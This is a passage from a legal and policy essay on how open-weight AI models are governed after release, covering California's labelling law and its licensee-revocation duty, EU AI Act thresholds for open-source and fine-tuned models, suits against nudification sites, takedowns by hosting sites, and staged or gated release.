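A licence or deposit binds only the users or hosts who agree to it, but a legislature can bind everyone in its territory, including someone who downloads a reposted model and never sees the developer's terms. City lawyers and hosting sites can also act against misuse without the developer's help. California required developers by law to police their own licensees, but dropped the strictest part of that duty less than two months after it took effect.

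### California's duty to revoke

The California AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to embed hidden information in the images, video and audio their systems generate, so that people can check where the content came from. A licensee with its own copy of the weights could switch this labelling off, so the original text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act (2024)* (2024), obliged developers to "require by contract" that licensees keep it working. A developer that knew a licensee had disabled the labels had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

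The statute gave developers a power they would struggle to get from a licence alone, though it left them no choice about when to use it. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, revoking permission to use them may have little legal effect, but the statute itself ordered the licensee to stop. According to TechInformed, government lawyers could seek an injunction against a licensee that carried on.

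The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the Act's start from January to 2 August 2026. By then legislators were working on a rewrite, SB 1000. Its June draft kept the duty to end the licence and shortened the deadline to 72 hours.

GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs jointly objected. Open-source licences are irrevocable so that people can build on a project without worrying that its owner will change their mind, and a developer who keeps a power to revoke cannot offer that assurance. The coalition added that the duty was unnecessary because the Act already applied directly to anyone who modified and deployed a system. It preferred the approach in an EU code of practice, which only requires developers of open models to tell users about good practice in the documentation.

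Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, the group that sued Vizio, thought this was misdirection. In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (2026), he pointed out that the MIT licence lets people who redistribute software add their own terms, that the GPL already ends the permission of anyone who breaks it, and that GitHub had not named any system the law would keep off the market. He is right that a developer could add a revocation clause to an MIT release. But a clause letting the developer withdraw the model would do little to reassure a start-up that chose it because nobody could withdraw it.

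The trade group TechNet objected instead that the bill made developers responsible for policing compliance further down the chain, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June draft, *California AI Transparency Act* (2026).

The Legislature largely gave way. Under the final text, published by CalMatters (2026) and in force since 30 September 2026, the process has four steps:

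1. The developer tells each licensee about its duties under the Act when it grants the licence.
2. If the developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours either to end the licensee's permission or to send a notice.
3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and sharing it, and must report which it did.
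4. If the licensee does not report back, or admits to having done neither, the developer reports it to the state's Attorney General.

If a developer learns on Monday that an advertising agency has stripped the labels from its image model, it has until Thursday to write to the agency. If it writes on Thursday, the agency has until the following Monday to restore the labels or stop using the model. The developer never has to revoke the licence, so it can use an irrevocable one such as Apache.

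Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that developers have no duty to monitor licensees. This spares them an impossible task, but it also gives them a reason not to look for breaches, since they don't have to report those they don't know about. The law's final text dropped the special provision for injunctions against licensees but kept a penalty of $5,000 per violation.

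The Act also covers a narrow subject. It does not require labels on text, so it would not have affected the stranger who retrained the polite chatbot Wren to write racist abuse. It does not forbid any particular use of a labelled image either.

### A duty compared with a right that nobody can waive

An artist whose right of integrity is inalienable cannot make a binding promise not to sue, but she can still choose not to sue. The original California rule gave developers no such choice, because a developer that knew of a breach had to revoke the licence, even if the licensee was its best customer. Moonshot could excuse Cursor for leaving out the name "Kimi K2.5" because the naming rule existed for Moonshot's benefit. California's labels exist for the benefit of people who look at pictures, so it makes sense that a developer cannot waive the requirement.

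Under the current rule, the developer can keep the customer but must disclose the breach if it continues. This is closer to the Italian rule that lets the government enforce a dead artist's right of integrity, because in both cases someone else can act when the party closest to the work would rather not.

The part of the Act that does not involve licences may be more important. Since September the Act has applied to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, whereas it previously covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. A post about the August draft on the blog The Build gives the example of a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion that a person in Sacramento can download. Whoever posted it would have to follow the Act even if they had never accepted Stable Diffusion's licence. Developers use pass-on clauses to try to bind people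 in this position, but the clauses mostly fail.

One drawback is that a hobbyist now has duties that legislators first wrote for very large companies. The Act softens this by letting small developers direct users to somebody else's tool for checking labels. Its requirements for open-weight models are less clear. Labels must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, but only as far as this is technically feasible. The Build points out that a person with the weights could remove a watermarking step in an afternoon. The text doesn't settle whether the feasibility exception excuses most open-weight models or the Act makes them very hard to publish lawfully.

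In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) argues that many AI bills assume one company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. He credits open-source developers with getting California to correct such assumptions, but warns that getting these corrections takes legal and technical expertise.

### Why European law rewards fewer restrictions

The EU's AI Act gives developers a reason to put fewer restrictions in their licences. It requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer can avoid this work by publishing the weights under a free and open-source licence, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. An exempt developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training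 data.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, limits the number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for some uses. Llama 4's threshold of 700 million monthly users and Mistral's revenue limit for Devstral 2 therefore look disqualifying.

A list of harmful uses is a harder case, because the exemption is for licences that let people use, modify and distribute a model freely. A broad ban, like BigScience's ban on medical advice, puts the exemption at risk. A narrow and proportionate safety term would be easier to defend. A careful developer might still drop its whole list, since the list is difficult to enforce and the documentation required without the exemption is certain to cost money. For a large company, though, the saving is probably too small to determine the choice.

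The AI Act also treats someone who changes a general-purpose model enough as the provider of the modified version, with duties that cover the modification. The guidelines set the threshold at one-third of the computing power used to train the original. A modifier who doesn't know how much computing power that training took can use one-third of 10²³ operations instead, or one-third of 10²⁵ if the original poses systemic risk.

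Cursor says its training of Composer 2 used about three times as much computing power as training the base model did, which is about nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model, Cursor would be responsible for its own modification under European law, whether or not Moonshot minded the missing credit.

Someone who strips a model's safeguards will almost never use enough compute to reach the threshold. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold would be about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, roughly 15,000 times what 10,000 steps of fine-tuning use. The stranger who made Gutter out of Wren would not count as a provider under this test.

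### Judging a modification by its consequences

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a test that would deal with this. It keeps a threshold for computing power but adds "consequence scanning", a structured check of whether the modification introduces a new risk or worsens an existing one. They borrow a method from engineering that lists the ways a product might fail, then ranks each failure by its severity, its likely frequency and how easy it is to notice.

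In one of their examples, a fine-tuned model wrongly accuses a law professor of a crime. They suppose the model learned a false connection because the company's training data happened to include several news reports of similar accusations at the same institution. The fine-tuning might have used very little computing power, so a test based on computing power would miss it. Consequence scanning at least requires somebody to ask what effects the new data could have.

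Hacker and Holweg would apply the same threshold in product liability law. A company that substantially modified a model would become its provider under the AI Act and its manufacturer under the revised Product Liability Directive, so it could have to pay for harm caused by a defect. Small companies would have simpler paperwork but would still be liable.

They also suggest a way to decide who is at fault. The original developer keeps a copy of the base model and tests it under standard conditions, while the modifier tests its own version in the setting where people will use it. If the modified model gives harmful answers and the base model does not, the modification is the likely cause. Wren's developer could defend itself against complaints about Gutter by putting the same questions to both models.

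The drawback is that a hospital can estimate its computing power before it starts fine-tuning, but may not know whether it has made a risk worse until it has finished, and a regulator may disagree with its assessment. The threshold would presumably need clear examples. A regulator still couldn't use either test to identify a person who modified a model at home under a false name. The threshold would mainly affect companies, which have more to lose and are the most likely to weaken safeguards by accident.

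### Public lawyers against "nudification" sites

Public authorities can also take action against businesses that misuse a model. In *People v. Sol Ecom*, filed in August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of several websites that turned ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. According to Henderson and Lemley, the complaint describes how people had modified open-source image models to make such pictures.

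The California Assembly committee, citing the complaint, said nudification sites received more than 200 million visits in the first six months of 2024. That February, fake nudes of 16 eighth-grade students circulated at a California middle school.

The city sued under California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful business practices, so its case did not depend on whether anybody owned the image models' weights or whether the websites had accepted a licence.

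The results have been modest. One defendant, Briver, settled in 2025 and agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent injunction. The payment is small for a business with this many visitors, though the injunction matters more. A case against a website also leaves the modified model in existence, so another company can put the same file behind a new website. Such cases work best against businesses that advertise and take payments, because investigators can trace the payments. Investigators have much less to trace when a pupil runs an image generator on his own computer.

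### Removal by hosting sites

A hosting site can act faster than a court because it only has to delete a page. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that its maker had fine-tuned on posts from a notoriously abusive section of the message board 4chan. Its base model, GPT-J, was under the Apache licence, which doesn't prohibit any uses, so Hugging Face could not cite a breach of a use restriction. It relied on its own judgement about what to host.

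Models removed from one site often reappear on another. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. Users reposted more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. The ban still made the models harder for casual users to find, and it showed that a payment company can have more influence over a host than the original model's developer does.

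California will soon give hosts a legal reason to remove some models. From 1 January 2027, a site that provides model weights for download must not knowingly offer a system without the required labels. The rule sets no minimum size for sites, so it could apply to a university's download page as well as Hugging Face. SB 1000 also extended the rule to far more models by removing the Act's exemption for developers with fewer than a million monthly users.

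A host cannot easily tell from a weights file whether a model labels the images it generates. The Build predicts that lawyers for hosting sites will not want to assess each model carefully, and will prefer automatic filters, blocks on users in California, or a rule that uploaders must certify their models. Any of these would probably remove some models that comply. The word "knowingly" protects a host that doesn't know what a model does, which gives hosts another reason not to check.

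### Who should decide?

Henderson and Lemley argue that legislatures should distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones, rather than developers doing so through terms of use. One of their objections is that a company that posts a list of forbidden uses is trying to make rules for millions of people who had no say in them, about something the company may not own. They also worry that such terms discourage safety research and protect companies that already dominate the market.

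They are "of two minds". Some of the restrictions are good for the world, and if courts refuse to enforce any of them, responsible developers will lose one of their few tools. But they still urge developers to rely more on technical measures, and policymakers not to trust promises of private enforcement until a court has tested them.

Defenders of licences can reply that legislation is slow, while a developer could rewrite a licence in an afternoon. Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 with a licence that forbade harassment. The federal Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of real people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, did not pass until May 2025. California's labelling law took almost two years to come into force and changed within weeks.

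But a faster rule is useful only if it has some effect, and no developer is known to have sued anyone for making sexual images during those three years. The Take It Down Act does much more for victims because it applies to everyone and requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. A victim does not have to persuade the image generator's developer to act.

A second defence is that licences state norms. Most people who download a model mean no harm, and they can learn from a clear list what the developer considers unacceptable. This is plausible for a short list of obvious harms, but less convincing when the developer does not seem to take its own list seriously. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even when their developers' terms said not to use them for professional advice. Users who notice this may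 reasonably conclude that the rest of the list is a formality too.

Licences can also give hosts grounds to remove a model, because a host can say it is applying the developer's rule, which is easier to defend than deciding for itself which models are immoral. That probably helps in borderline cases. The GPT-4chan case suggests that hosts don't need a licence's backing in extreme ones, since they can write the same rule into their own terms and apply it to every model they host. A host also has a direct agreement with the person who uploaded the model, which the developer often lacks.

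A developer knows things about its model that a legislature does not, such as which languages it translates badly, but it can publish these as warnings rather than prohibitions. For serious harms to other people, Henderson and Lemley seem to have the better argument. A statute can protect the victims directly and apply to people who never agreed to the developer's terms. It can also include one exception for safety research, so that researchers don't have to check every developer's terms.

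Leaving enforcement to governments depends on them writing reasonable laws and enforcing them. An activist might prefer licences that nobody enforces to a statute that a hostile government enforces. Some harms also cross borders, which makes them harder for government lawyers to pursue.

A middle position is for a government to supervise private terms. Henderson and Lemley quote a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which considered having an agency review and approve model licences before developers released the weights. Approval would answer the objection that companies are making rules by themselves. But it would not make an unowned file ownable, or bind people who never agreed to the licence, unless the law requiring approval also provided for that.

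### Keeping control by delaying the transfer

The same report discusses requiring staged release, in which a developer gives access to progressively more people while it studies the risks. Z.AI voluntarily staged its release of GLM-5.3. Staging lets a developer keep the control it has as the model's host for longer, and cancel the release if testing goes badly, but it can do neither once it posts the weights.

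The delay can still be valuable. If the early testers find that a model helps people break into computer networks, the developer can retrain it, and the owners of the networks have time to fix the weaknesses it found. But a short test will miss misuse that takes months to develop. Waiting another six months may also achieve little if another developer is about to publish an equally capable model, because people may misuse that one instead.

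Under gated release, the developer hands over the weights but chooses who gets them. Applicants might have to give their name, explain their purpose and accept the licence before downloading them. The developer then has some of the advantages of a signed licence with a known customer, and can give each recipient a copy with a different fingerprint.

The trouble is that a single leak can undo it. If each recipient independently has a probability p of leaking the weights in a year, the chance that at least one of n recipients does so is

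1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights within a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5 percent with 50 recipients and about 63 percent with 1,000. The first LLaMA, which Meta offered only to approved researchers, leaked in about a week.

A developer can lower the risk by approving fewer people or checking them more carefully, but both have drawbacks. A small, little-known university may wait longer than a large company, or never get an answer. People who want to build on a model without asking permission, like the New Zealand broadcaster with its Māori speech models, lose much of what open weights offered them. Gating therefore suits a model that is too risky to publish and useful mainly to a few institutions, such as one trained to find security flaws. For a general chatbot that a developer hopes millions of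 people will adopt, gating mostly postpones the decision about whether to publish the weights.
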